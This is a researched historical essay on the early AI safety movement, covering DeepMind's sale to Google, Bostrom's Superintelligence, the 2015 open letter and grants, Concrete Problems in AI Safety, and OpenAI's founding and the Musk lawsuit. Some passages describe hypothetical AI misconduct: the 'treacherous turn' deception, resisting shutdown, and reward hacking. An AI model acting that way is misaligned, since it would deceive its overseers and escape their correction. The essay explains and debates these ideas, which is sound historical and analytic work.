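Legg suggested that human-level AI would be about five years away when a machine could learn a wide range of games from visual input and apply what it learned in one game to others. DeepMind soon built a program that learned to play Atari games such as Space Invaders, Pong and Breakout from screen images. It had to learn each game from scratch, so it met only part of his condition.

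Legg led DeepMind's safety research in these years, and tianpan.co calls him the first person to hold that role at a major AI lab. The company's best-known safety papers came out in 2016 and later, after the sale. Before then, it relied mostly on its leaders to keep its work safe. The founders believed they could protect the world because they understood the risks. Suleyman saw no contradiction between recognizing those risks and building AI, and has said the aim was to reduce the harm from these technologies without stopping or pausing them.

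Hassabis wanted the best scientists to work together on a single project, perhaps somewhere secluded, as physicists had on the atomic bomb. Bostrom calls a world in which one decision-maker has no serious rivals a "singleton". If only one careful group could build AGI, it could take as long as it needed. The plan depended on nobody else catching up, and on the group staying careful without competitors or outsiders to check it.

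### Why DeepMind sold

Hassabis had always told his employees that DeepMind would stay independent, because he thought independence was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. Competition for researchers changed his mind. In late 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, and two of his students auctioned themselves to technology companies. DeepMind took part but soon dropped out, and Google won with a bid of $44 million, nearly $15 million a person. DeepMind's investors kept asking about its product, and the company couldn't expect to keep its best people at those prices.

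Google and Facebook were interested in buying DeepMind by the end of that year. Musk may have encouraged Google's interest by boasting to Larry Page about his stake in DeepMind. Page then saw a demonstration of the Atari program. The founders would sell only if nobody could use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversaw any AGI. Suleyman pushed hardest for the board, though he had the weakest links to the futurists who had long worried about AGI.

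It isn't clear how much the conditions affected the outcome. Metz and colleagues report that Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook offered the founders more money but refused the terms, which suggests that they accepted less money for the sake of safety. But in Mallaby's account, Hassabis went to dinner at Zuckerberg's house mainly to put pressure on Google. Zuckerberg was thrilled about AI, so Hassabis tried mentioning augmented reality and then 3D printing. Zuckerberg was just as thrilled about those, and Hassabis concluded that Zuckerberg didn't understand how much more important AI was.

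Both stories can be true. But if Hassabis never seriously considered Facebook, the founders lost little when it refused the conditions, and their commitment to those conditions was tested much less than the first version implies. Computing power seems to have mattered more than the conditions. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that Musk's bid failed because Hassabis pointed out that Musk had no serious computers. Google had plenty, and it let DeepMind stay in London, where it eventually spent nearly a billion dollars a year on research.

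Google accepted the conditions, which was unusual for a buyer of its size. This is the clearest sign from these years that worry about AGI changed what a large company agreed to.

### What became of the conditions

The ethics board first met on 14 August 2015, more than a year and a half after the sale, in a conference room next to Musk's office at SpaceX. Musk attended, along with Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. They heard DeepMind's plans, and within months both were backing a rival, OpenAI. Hassabis felt that they had double-crossed him.

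Google never published a list of the board's members, and there is no public evidence that the board ever stopped or changed a project. To control AGI, the board would have needed access to the research, the authority to forbid parts of it, and a way to make Google comply. There is no public evidence that it had even regular access to the research.

DeepMind's leaders then tried to get the protection in other ways. In 2016 they set up a panel of outside reviewers for their work with British hospitals, but the panel closed after Google took over that work in 2018. They also spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, so that Google would not have sole control over the most powerful systems. Google ended those talks in 2021. Mallaby devotes a chapter to the attempts to break away, and told his audience that Hassabis disliked the chapter.

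DeepMind lost any remaining chance of independence after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is war." Google soon merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory and put Hassabis in charge of the combined laboratory. He gained a great deal of power inside Google, but his laboratory was now responsible for the company's main products and under pressure to release them quickly.

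The ban on military use did not last either. In February 2025 Google dropped its public promise not to build AI for weapons, in a statement Hassabis co-wrote. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* (2026) reports that the researcher Alex Turner resigned after failing to stop Google from letting the US Department of War use its models for almost anything, including autonomous weapons. The essay contrasts this with the terms of the 2014 sale and calls it "a cautionary tale".

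The founders' loss of bargaining power after the sale explains much of this. While Google and Facebook were both interested, the founders could refuse to sell. After the sale, they could only argue or resign, and Google could replace anyone who resigned. Conditions on a sale are most effective when someone outside the company can enforce them. A court could have done so if the contract was clear enough, but nobody has published the contract, and the founders never sued.

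Hassabis has not disowned the sale. According to Mallaby, he prefers to choose his moments and work behind the scenes rather than fight in public. In 2023, for example, he suggested to the British prime minister that Britain host an international conference on AI safety and invite China, and it did. TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on The Infinity Machine* (2026), a summary of an interview, reports Mallaby's view that Hassabis succeeded as an inventor and failed as a steward. It adds that Hassabis daydreams about retiring to the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton but is too competitive to leave.

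Hassabis no longer seems to expect AI companies to restrain themselves. In June 2026 he told an audience at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that he feared a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories, and called for "smart regulation". He has also proposed an American standards body for the laboratories, modelled on the one that oversees stockbrokers. Even an ethics board that worked perfectly at one company could not have prevented such a race, because it had no authority over the others.

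### Joining a company or warning from outside

DeepMind gave people who feared AGI their first practical chance to join a well-funded company whose founders shared their worry, rather than stay outside and try to persuade everyone else.

Working at DeepMind let Legg study real systems, which he thought safety research needed, and help decide what the company worked on. Mallaby argues that if Hassabis had resigned and become a physicist at Princeton, others would have gone on building the same machines, so staying may be a legitimate choice. This argument is strongest if Hassabis's replacement would care less about safety, but almost anyone at any laboratory could use it. It also doesn't account for the possibility that an exceptional scientist who stays will bring AGI forward by several years, leaving others less time to make it safe.

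People outside AI companies remained free to say that a company should stop, but Legg had pointed out that warnings carried a risk too. In the 2011 interview he said that awareness of the dangers of AI was too low, but that raising it "could well be a double edged sword". He thought that by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, companies and governments might be secretly panicking, and an arms race could follow. Hassabis's own experience illustrated the risk. He warned Elon Musk about superintelligence over lunch in the SpaceX cafeteria, and about three years later Musk helped to start OpenAI, which became DeepMind's most important rival.

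## 2014–2017: the danger of superintelligent AI becomes a respectable research subject

When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, most of the people warning publicly about superintelligent machines were transhumanists, a few philosophers and their donors. Three years later, thousands of researchers had signed an open letter on making AI safe and beneficial, and universities had accepted grants to work on it. The letter's claim differed from the earlier warnings and did not mention superintelligence.

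### Bostrom's book

Bostrom published *Superintelligence* with Oxford University Press in July 2014. It became a *New York Times* bestseller. Its core argument has six premises:

1. People will probably build machines as intelligent as themselves, perhaps this century.
2. Such machines may become superintelligent soon afterwards, too quickly for rivals or governments to respond.
3. The first superintelligence may therefore gain enough power to decide the future alone.
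4. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.
5. Most final goals give a machine the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on, keeping its aims unchanged and gathering resources.
6. Nobody knows how to specify human values precisely enough for a machine to pursue them safely.

Bostrom concluded that building a superintelligence before learning to control it would by default end in catastrophe, quite possibly extinction. He also warned against relying on tests, because a machine with a goal its makers would reject has good reason to behave well while it is weak and to act on that goal once nobody can stop it. He called this change in behavior the "treacherous turn".

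Readers of the old mailing lists would have recognised most of these ideas. The idea of an intelligence explosion came from Good, and Yudkowsky had argued for years that intelligence and goals are independent. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had described the shared intermediate goals in 2008. Bostrom organised these ideas and defended them in the careful style of an Oxford philosopher.

The premises about speed and a single winner are probably the weakest. If machines improve gradually, as Hanson and More expected, people may have time to correct mistakes, and many competing systems may keep each other in check. A reader can have such doubts and still take the argument seriously. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, given the ones before it, should give the whole chain

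0.8⁶ ≈ 26%.

That is a high probability for a catastrophe, although the inputs are guesses. The evidence for the first premise was mostly opinion too. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018) cites a survey that Bostrom helped to run in 2012 and 2013. The median AI expert in the survey gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075.

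Pueyo, an ecologist, objects that Bostrom and others treated a political problem as a technical one. Even if engineers solved Bostrom's control problem and could give machines exactly the goals their owners choose, companies would still compete, and those that put growth above everything else would tend to displace the rest. Pueyo argues that the machines could then serve the growth of companies while most people lost their income and, eventually, the owners lost control as well.

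### Famous supporters

In April 2014, three months before Bostrom's book came out, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published an article warning that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake ever". Musk recommended the book on Twitter in August, and in October he said AI was probably "our biggest existential threat". Bill Gates said in January 2015 that he agreed with Musk and didn't understand why some people were unconcerned.

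Hawking, Musk and Gates brought publicity, but none of them did AI research. Russell, a Berkeley professor, was more important because he and Peter Norvig had written the standard AI textbook. Its 2009 edition discussed Yudkowsky's Friendly AI, so Russell knew of the idea more than four years before the article.

Some of these supporters had ties to one another. Jaan Tallinn, who became interested in the subject through Yudkowsky's essays, co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012 with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees. Hawking and Musk became advisers. In 2014 Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit that relied almost entirely on volunteers, with Tegmark and three others. These ties make the endorsements weaker evidence than if the same number of people had reached the same view independently.

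### The meeting in Puerto Rico

The new institute's first big project was a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), Tallinn paid for all of it and 79 people took part. The organisers kept the meeting secret until it was over, admitted no journalists, and let nobody share another person's talk or remarks without permission. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) explains that these rules were meant to encourage candour. A professor could ask a naive question about superintelligence without it appearing in sensational news stories the next day. But the rules also make it hard for outsiders to learn who persuaded whom.

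All three DeepMind founders sat on the scientific organising committee, along with Russell, Norvig and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. The programme began with economics and moved on to how and when people might create human-level AI. The organisers asked speakers to leave questions about machines' goals until the next session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Bostrom, Tallinn, Musk and the computer scientist Bart Selman spoke there, and Legg, Vinge and Yudkowsky were on the panel. The last morning covered law and ethics.

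Hanson also attended. He was one of several participants who had argued about Vinge's singularity by email in 1998 and were now discussing it with Google's general counsel. The participants' biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) list Google staff from public policy and executive communications as well as research. A mathematician from MIRI gave "Friendly AI" as a research subject. János Kramár, one of the local organisers, had been a visiting fellow at MIRI's forerunner in 2010.

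Mainstream AI researchers had already examined the subject in 2008 and 2009, when Horvitz and Selman led a study of AI's long-term future for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the main American society of AI researchers. According to Pueyo, the study's participants mostly doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion, but some wanted more research on it. Some leading researchers were therefore already interested when Tallinn's money and the institute's volunteers made possible a larger meeting that produced a definite result.

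### A letter that almost anyone could sign

More than 70 people, including Bostrom, Yudkowsky and DeepMind's founders, had signed an open letter on robust AI research by 11 January 2015, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). By the end of the year, the letter had over 8,600 signatures.

The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) begins with progress in areas such as speech recognition and self-driving cars, and with the prospect of ending disease and poverty. It then recommends research on how to get these benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls". Its central demand is that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It does not use the words "superintelligence", "extinction" or "existential".

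The bolder material was in an attached list of research priorities, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, published in the AI society's own magazine. Daniel Dewey worked at Bostrom's institute. The priorities included four problems that any engineer would recognise:

- Verification: did the designers build the system correctly?
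- Validity: did they build the right system?
- Security: can an attacker manipulate it?
- Control: if they made a mistake, can people still correct it?

Bostrom's worry about a misspecified goal falls under validity, and the problem of a machine that resists being switched off falls under control. Someone who thought superintelligence was centuries away could support work in all four areas. The document also discussed machines that surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Pueyo quotes its judgement that few researchers would confidently call the chance of success in building them "negligible".

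A signature on the letter is therefore weak evidence of what the signer thought of Bostrom's argument. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, and Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, both signed, though they publicly rejected the fear of superintelligence. The signatures show that research on making AI reliable had become respectable, which is a much weaker claim than Bostrom's.

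### Where Musk's money went

Musk announced a $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute a few days after the letter came out. In the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, he says he gave the money because leading researchers had called AI safety important. That can only be part of the reason, because he had worried about AI since meeting Hassabis in about 2012. Pueyo mentions a less flattering theory, that the gift was meant to head off a public backlash against AI.

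About 300 teams asked for a total of $105 million, and 37 received grants. Sorted by title, the grants divide roughly as follows:

| Kind of work | Grants | Amount | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical research | 24 | $3.83 million | 57% |
| Long-term strategy and forecasting | 4 | $1.77 million | 26% |
| Policy, law, economics and professional ethics | 7 | $0.90 million | 13% |
| Training | 2 | $0.20 million | 3% |

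The amounts add up to $6.7 million, but the annual report that lists them gives a total of $7.1 million, and the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives $6.5 million.

Bostrom received $1.5 million for a research centre that Oxford and Cambridge would share. The table counts this grant as long-term strategy, but the institute described the centre's subject as policy. The grant could reasonably go in the policy row instead, which would give policy 36% and long-term strategy 4%. Bostrom's centre, MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality together received about $1.9 million, or 29% of the total, so most of the money went to people outside the older networks. Russell's $343,000 was the largest grant for a single project, and MIRI's two projects received $299,000 between them.

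Many of the technical projects would have made sense without any theory of superintelligence. Thomas Dietterich, then president of the AI society, received $200,000 to study how a system can detect situations its designers never anticipated and then act cautiously or ask for help. Others were closer to the older concerns. Paul Christiano, who had worked on logic at a MIRI workshop in 2012, received $50,000 to study machines that make the decisions a human operator would have made if asked. This resembles Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition, applied to one person instead of all of humanity.

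Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to the grant round. Its *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that only $6 million of Musk's gift was available for the round, in three equal yearly instalments, and that good proposals would otherwise have gone unfunded. Staff thought the programme was very unlikely to have supported the extra projects without Open Philanthropy's money. This is good evidence of influence, though they admitted that some of the teams might have found funding elsewhere.

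Dario Amodei, then one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, helped review the first applications. Staff also disclosed many personal ties. MIRI's director shared a house with two research analysts at GiveWell, where Open Philanthropy had begun, and five applicants had links to Bostrom's institute. Staff were nonetheless satisfied that the outside review panel had judged proposals on quality. Their main reservations were that the process was rushed and that advice to ask for less than $100,000 may have driven away strong teams. They suspected this was one reason there were few projects on deep learning, the method behind most of the decade's progress.

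### From Friendly AI to a cleaning robot

In 2002 the Singularity Institute was still asking for donations towards building a smarter-than-human machine that could solve cancer and world hunger. Its appeal, quoted in Gleiberman's *Effective Altruism* (2023), called the Singularity the "most effective means we know" of turning money into good. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues published in June 2016, used a more ordinary machine as its typical example, an office cleaning robot.

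| Text | The machine | What might go wrong | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singularity Institute, 2001–2004 | A self-improving superintelligence | It kills everyone | Build a Friendly one first |
| *Superintelligence*, 2014 | The first superintelligence | It pursues a badly chosen goal and nobody can stop it | Solve the control problem in advance |
| Open letter, 2015 | "Increasingly capable AI systems" | "Potential pitfalls" | Fund research in many fields |
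| *Concrete Problems*, 2016 | A cleaning robot | Accidents | Run experiments |

The six authors worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Three of them had taken part in the grant programme: Amodei as a reviewer, and Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt as recipients. They chose the modest wording on purpose. In their introduction they wrote that discussing accidents didn't require extreme scenarios about superintelligent agents, and that such scenarios could make the discussion needlessly speculative. They described five problems:

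- Negative side effects. The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room. Bostrom's paperclip machine destroys the world for the same reason, since its goal gives no value to anything except paperclips.
- Reward hacking. A robot that earns points for seeing no mess can close its eyes. Yudkowsky's smiley-face machine of 2004 goes wrong in the same way.
- Scalable oversight. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a lost phone, and people don't have time to check every object. The older worry was that nobody could supervise a mind much faster and cleverer than any person.
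- Safe exploration. The robot should try new ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. In 2001 Yudkowsky had wanted a first AI that made no irrecoverable errors.
- Distributional shift. Habits that are safe in an office may be dangerous in a factory. Yudkowsky had made the same point about superintelligence to Amodei in 2013.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* also connects the first three problems to Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's work. The other two have mixed origins, because engineers had long studied both for ordinary reasons.

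Recasting the worries this way let researchers test solutions. Suppose the robot loses one point per second, and the route through the vase takes 8 seconds while the route around it takes 10. The robot scores −8 by going through and −10 by going around, so it breaks the vase. If it also loses 5 points for breaking the vase, the scores become −13 and −10, and it goes around. But the designers can't list everything in the room that matters, so they might penalise every change the robot makes. Then it also loses points for opening a door, and if the penalty is large enough, it does nothing. A student can build a simulation of this in an afternoon and measure whether a new method does better, which nobody could do with extrapolated volition.

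"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also proposed "trip wires", weaknesses that designers deliberately leave in a system to catch it trying to cheat. Tallinn had argued for trip wires in 2011, in discussions with Karnofsky and Amodei, and Bostrom discussed them in his book. Amodei may have got the idea from Tallinn, from Bostrom or from neither.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) used a cleaning robot that makes mistakes as its main example. It left out Bostrom's "treacherous turn," in which an AI pretends to be harmless until it is strong enough to resist its owners. That scenario was among the most alarming parts of his argument, and the hardest to study on the systems of 2016.

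### The sceptics

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, said in 2015 that he didn't worry about evil AI for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. He thought the problem was too remote to work on productively, and that talk of killer robots distracted people from the jobs that machines would soon take over. Russell later countered that AI research was more like working hard to move everyone to Mars without asking what they would breathe there.

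LeCun objected that people want to survive and dominate because evolution gave them those drives, and that a machine will have them only if someone builds them in. This is a good answer to the fear, found in films, that robots will resent people, but Bostrom's fifth premise doesn't depend on instinct. Russell gave the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from doing that.

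The coffee robot example shows that self-preservation can follow from a harmless goal, but not that real machines will pursue one goal so single-mindedly or that engineers would fail to add a rule about off switches. LeCun expected such rules to be fairly easy to design and Russell did not, a disagreement that research could help settle.

Etzioni accused the worriers of confusing intelligence with autonomy. He wrote in December 2014 that expecting an AI to act for its own purposes was like expecting a calculator to start making its own calculations. Karnofsky's case for tool AI had been similar. In 2016 Etzioni also questioned whether experts agreed with Bostrom. He asked 193 fellows of the AI society when people would achieve superintelligence as Bostrom defined it, and 80 replied:

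- none chose the next 10 years
- 6 chose 10 to 25 years
- 54 chose more than 25 years
- 20 chose never.

Etzioni combined the last two groups and reported that 92.5% considered superintelligence "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Russell replied that "more than 25 years" could mean 30, well within the lifetime of today's children. They also pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would come, not whether it would be dangerous. Three-quarters of respondents expected it eventually. The survey is decent evidence that few leading researchers thought superintelligence was close, but Bostrom's argument didn't depend on its being close.

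### The Asilomar principles

The Future of Life Institute held a second conference in January 2017 at Asilomar, California, where biologists had agreed on limits to genetic engineering in 1975. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017) calls it a sequel to the Puerto Rico conference. The participants discussed a long list of proposed principles, and the organisers kept the 23 that at least 90% of participants supported.

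Five of the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles dealt with research, including its funding and a plea for teams not to cut corners on safety to win a race. Thirteen covered ethics and values, such as privacy, transparency and human control. The last five dealt with the longer term and returned to vocabulary that had been kept out of the 2015 letter. One called for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks", another called for strict controls on systems that improve or copy themselves, and the last would allow superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity.

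LeCun and Hassabis both signed the principles. The long-term principles were still cautious enough for a sceptic to accept. One of them notes that there is no consensus and advises against strong assumptions about how capable AI can become. Like Foresight's 1999 rules for nanotechnology, the principles were voluntary and did not require anyone to stop anything they were already doing.

Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, attributes the influence of these meetings to their timing, because experts tend to have most effect when an issue is new and officials haven't yet decided how to think about it. Belfield argues that activism in 2015 helped to set the terms of debate about safe and beneficial AI, which governments then used in their national strategies. More than a dozen other sets of principles followed Asilomar. Belfield works at the Cambridge centre that Tallinn co-founded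 and so had an interest in this conclusion. The sequence of events is consistent with the argument, but governments could have taken similar language from elsewhere.

### Was safety a disguise?

Gleiberman thinks the change of wording was a strategy. In this account, transhumanists realised around 2000 that open enthusiasm for technology was hurting their cause, so they presented themselves as protecting the world from dangerous technology while still working to bring it about. Gleiberman calls this "inoculation", which means admitting a project's flaws in advance so that criticism does less damage. Effective altruism then served as a "Trojan horse" that carried their programme into respectable institutions.

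There is some direct evidence for this. In 2002 James Hughes, a leading member of the World Transhumanist Association, advised transhumanists to emphasise safety and fairness to win public support. Bostrom still wanted the technology developed, and told a journalist in 2015 that it would be "a huge tragedy if machine intelligence were never developed".

But the worry predates the strategy. Bostrom's warnings on the Extropians' list date from 1996, and he was writing to other transhumanists, who needed no reassurance that transhumanism was respectable. Yudkowsky began to change his mind in 2000, two years before Hughes gave his advice, and came to believe that his own earlier designs would have killed everyone, an unlikely admission from someone inventing a concern for public relations. Thiel, who did want the technology, complained that the group had turned Luddite. In 2025 the Future of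 Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and a scientific consensus that it can be done safely, which is hard to explain as a way of promoting the technology.

Gleiberman is right that the presentation of concerns about superintelligent AI was often deliberate. MIRI dropped "Singularity" from its name partly because the word put people off, and the organisers of the Puerto Rico conference produced a letter that LeCun and Yudkowsky could both sign. But people can market a sincere worry carefully, and the evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that the concern itself was a cover.

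Gleiberman also argues that, whatever anyone's motives, research done in the name of safety often helps build the technology it is supposed to make safe. One example is the Berkeley roboticist Pieter Abbeel, who received safety funding from Open Philanthropy and later co-founded a company that makes warehouse robots. That example is weak, because Abbeel was already prominent before the grants and might well have started the company anyway. The general point is stronger, since a machine that reliably does what its owner wants is also a better product. The 2015 letter presented progress in AI as a fact and focused on how to make it go well. Its signatories did not have to say whether anyone should build AGI, so both people who hoped to build it and people who feared it could sign.

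## 2015–2022: OpenAI, Open Philanthropy and the founding of Anthropic

By May 2015, four months after the open letter, Sam Altman wanted to build AGI himself. Altman ran Y Combinator, a California firm that invests in early-stage startups, and had published two essays about the danger of AGI earlier that year.

Altman's *Machine intelligence, part 1* calls superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and recommends Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the subject. Its main argument, that a machine could wipe people out without hating them, is also Bostrom's. Altman compared this to people washing their hands, which kills bacteria without any ill will towards them. David Musick had used bacteria to make much the same point on the Extropians' list in 1996, though nothing suggests that Altman had read him.

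In the second essay, reprinted in *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2*, Altman asked governments to regulate AI. He wanted companies to show regulators their systems' capabilities periodically, and suggested requiring human approval for each step in a program's self-improvement. He doubted that such rules would prevent anything except accidents, because people would always be the weak link, and he mentioned the AI-in-a-box experiments that Yudkowsky had begun in 2002. The best outcomes he could imagine included people uploading themselves and living forever in computers. He thanked seven people for reading drafts, including Karnofsky, Muehlhauser and "especially" Dario Amodei.

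Altman therefore knew the network's ideas well and some of its members personally. The essays don't show what he believed before he met those members, and they don't propose that he start his own AGI project.

### Why the founders started OpenAI

On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, with some kind of nonprofit holding the technology for the world. The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of messages from Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's website.

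A month later Altman proposed that five people should govern the technology: Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, Dustin Moskovitz and himself. None of them was a safety researcher, but Moskovitz's fortune funded Open Philanthropy. Altman wanted safety to be "a first-class requirement". He was also planning a public letter on regulation, but suggested waiting to release it until the project was under way. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

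Musk has since given a different explanation. In April 2026, he testified that "the reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). Musk said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. By Musk's account, Page replied that this would be fine as long as the AI survived, and accused him of favouring his own species (Aaj News, *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*).

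Transhumanists such as Moravec, Yudkowsky and Bostrom had been debating this since the 1990s. Page had supported Singularity University, but there is no evidence that he took his view from any of these people.

Musk probably did not invent the quarrel for the trial, since journalists had described it before he sued. Its date matters more, and accounts disagree on it. In their history of the AI race, Metz and colleagues place it at Musk's birthday party in July 2015, after he had agreed to Altman's plan. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk places it at a birthday party in 2013. If Isaacson is right, the quarrel may explain why Musk was receptive to Altman's email. Whichever date is correct, the quarrel doesn't explain why Altman sent the email.

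Musk and Altman both feared Google, which by then owned DeepMind. Musk testified that Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Altman testified that Google's lead had almost stopped him from starting, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). In February 2016, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Musk, a rival, was presumably describing Hassabis's hope for a single careful project.

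The two laboratories also competed for staff. On 11 December 2015, the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone he had hired. OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 the next day and asked each of them to promise to ignore other offers. Musk had insisted on announcing $1 billion in commitments instead of $100 million, so that OpenAI wouldn't sound "hopeless" next to Google and Facebook. As a nonprofit, OpenAI raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others, according to Fortune (2024).

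### Should AI be open?

OpenAI's founders thought they could prevent a dangerous monopoly by sharing their work. Altman told an interviewer that if many people had AIs of similar power, those AIs could together stop the occasional bad actor. Six days after OpenAI's launch, Scott Alexander, one of the rationalist community's most popular writers, attacked this idea in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex.

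Alexander imagined a race between Dr. Good, who would spend years testing an AI before running it at full power, and Dr. Amoral, who would skip the testing. Dr. Amoral would win a fair race, so the best hope is that the most talented researchers join Dr. Good and give him a long lead. But if Dr. Good publishes everything he learns, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch the machine on, so the most careless person in the world determines how soon the AI is run.

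Alexander accepted that openness makes sense if AI improves slowly and people can easily control it, because the main danger then is that one company owns it. He thought openness wouldn't help if a machine went from the intelligence of a cow to far beyond that of people in a month. He gave no probability for such a jump, but argued that extinction would be much worse than even Google taking over the world.

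This objection reached the founders. On 2 January 2016 someone whose name is redacted in the court record sent Musk a link to the essay, and Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, replied within the hour. He summarised the argument correctly and wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He explained that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing helped with recruitment in the meantime. Musk replied, "Yup." The exchange became public in 2024.

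In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), Bostrom thought that sharing safety methods and goals was probably good for everyone, but that sharing source code and scientific results could make the race to develop AI so close that no team could win it while taking precautions. Krakovna noted in *Clopen AI* (2016) that safety researchers disagreed about openness. Many feared secrecy because it could leave a small group to choose an AGI's values.

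MIRI publicly welcomed OpenAI. In *OpenAI and other news* (2015), MIRI's director, Nate Soares, wrote that he had been talking to Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman while they assembled their team. He looked forward to working together and was optimistic that OpenAI would produce promising safety research. In November 2021, Soares added a correction, recalling that he had felt "some cautious optimism plus a bunch of pessimism" but had written only from the optimism.

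MIRI stayed separate and continued its own mathematical research, for the reasons Yudkowsky had given in 2013. Amodei and Paul Christiano joined OpenAI.

### The fight for control and the lawsuit

By 2017 the founders doubted that donations would be enough. Sutskever told Musk in July that OpenAI needed to increase its number of graphics processors, the chips that train neural networks, from 600 to 5,000 as soon as possible. He guessed that AGI would eventually take less than $10 billion of hardware. The founders discussed creating a for-profit company. Musk wanted to be its chief executive and to "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected his control to shrink quickly.

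On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman objected in an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They reminded Musk that OpenAI was meant to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", which he feared Hassabis might create, and warned that his terms would let him become a dictator. They also could not understand why Altman wanted the title of chief executive so much, and asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" Musk replied nine minutes later that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay.

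This email is some of the best evidence of the founders' motives, because Sutskever and Brockman were privately criticising their partners and themselves. They admitted that the prospect of making money had stopped them from raising the question of control earlier. Fear of AGI and personal ambition reinforced each other, because the more powerful the founders expected AGI to be, the more it mattered which of them was in charge.

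Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. Its first investors could receive up to 100 times their investment, and anything beyond that would belong to the nonprofit. A year earlier Altman had been considering a cap of 50 times.

Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had in effect stolen a charity. OpenAI replied that he had agreed to a for-profit structure in 2017 and left because he couldn't control it (OpenAI, *The truth Elon left out*). Altman testified that the change was the only way to raise enough money (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). Musk told the jury that nobody seeking to profit from AI could be trusted with it, then acknowledged that his own AI company, xAI, was for-profit (Axios, *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, 2026).

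The nine jurors rejected Musk's claims on 18 May 2026, after deliberating for two hours, because he had missed the three-year deadline for suing. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge agreed and dismissed the claims, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. Nobody ruled on whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust or whether the founders had broken it. A lawyer quoted in Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* said the case also left open how much freedom a nonprofit has to restructure after making promises to donors and the public. Musk said he would appeal.

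### Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant

In March 2017, a few months before the fight over control, Open Philanthropy announced a three-year, $30 million grant to OpenAI. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Open Philanthropy said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It hoped in particular to influence how OpenAI approached safety and governance.

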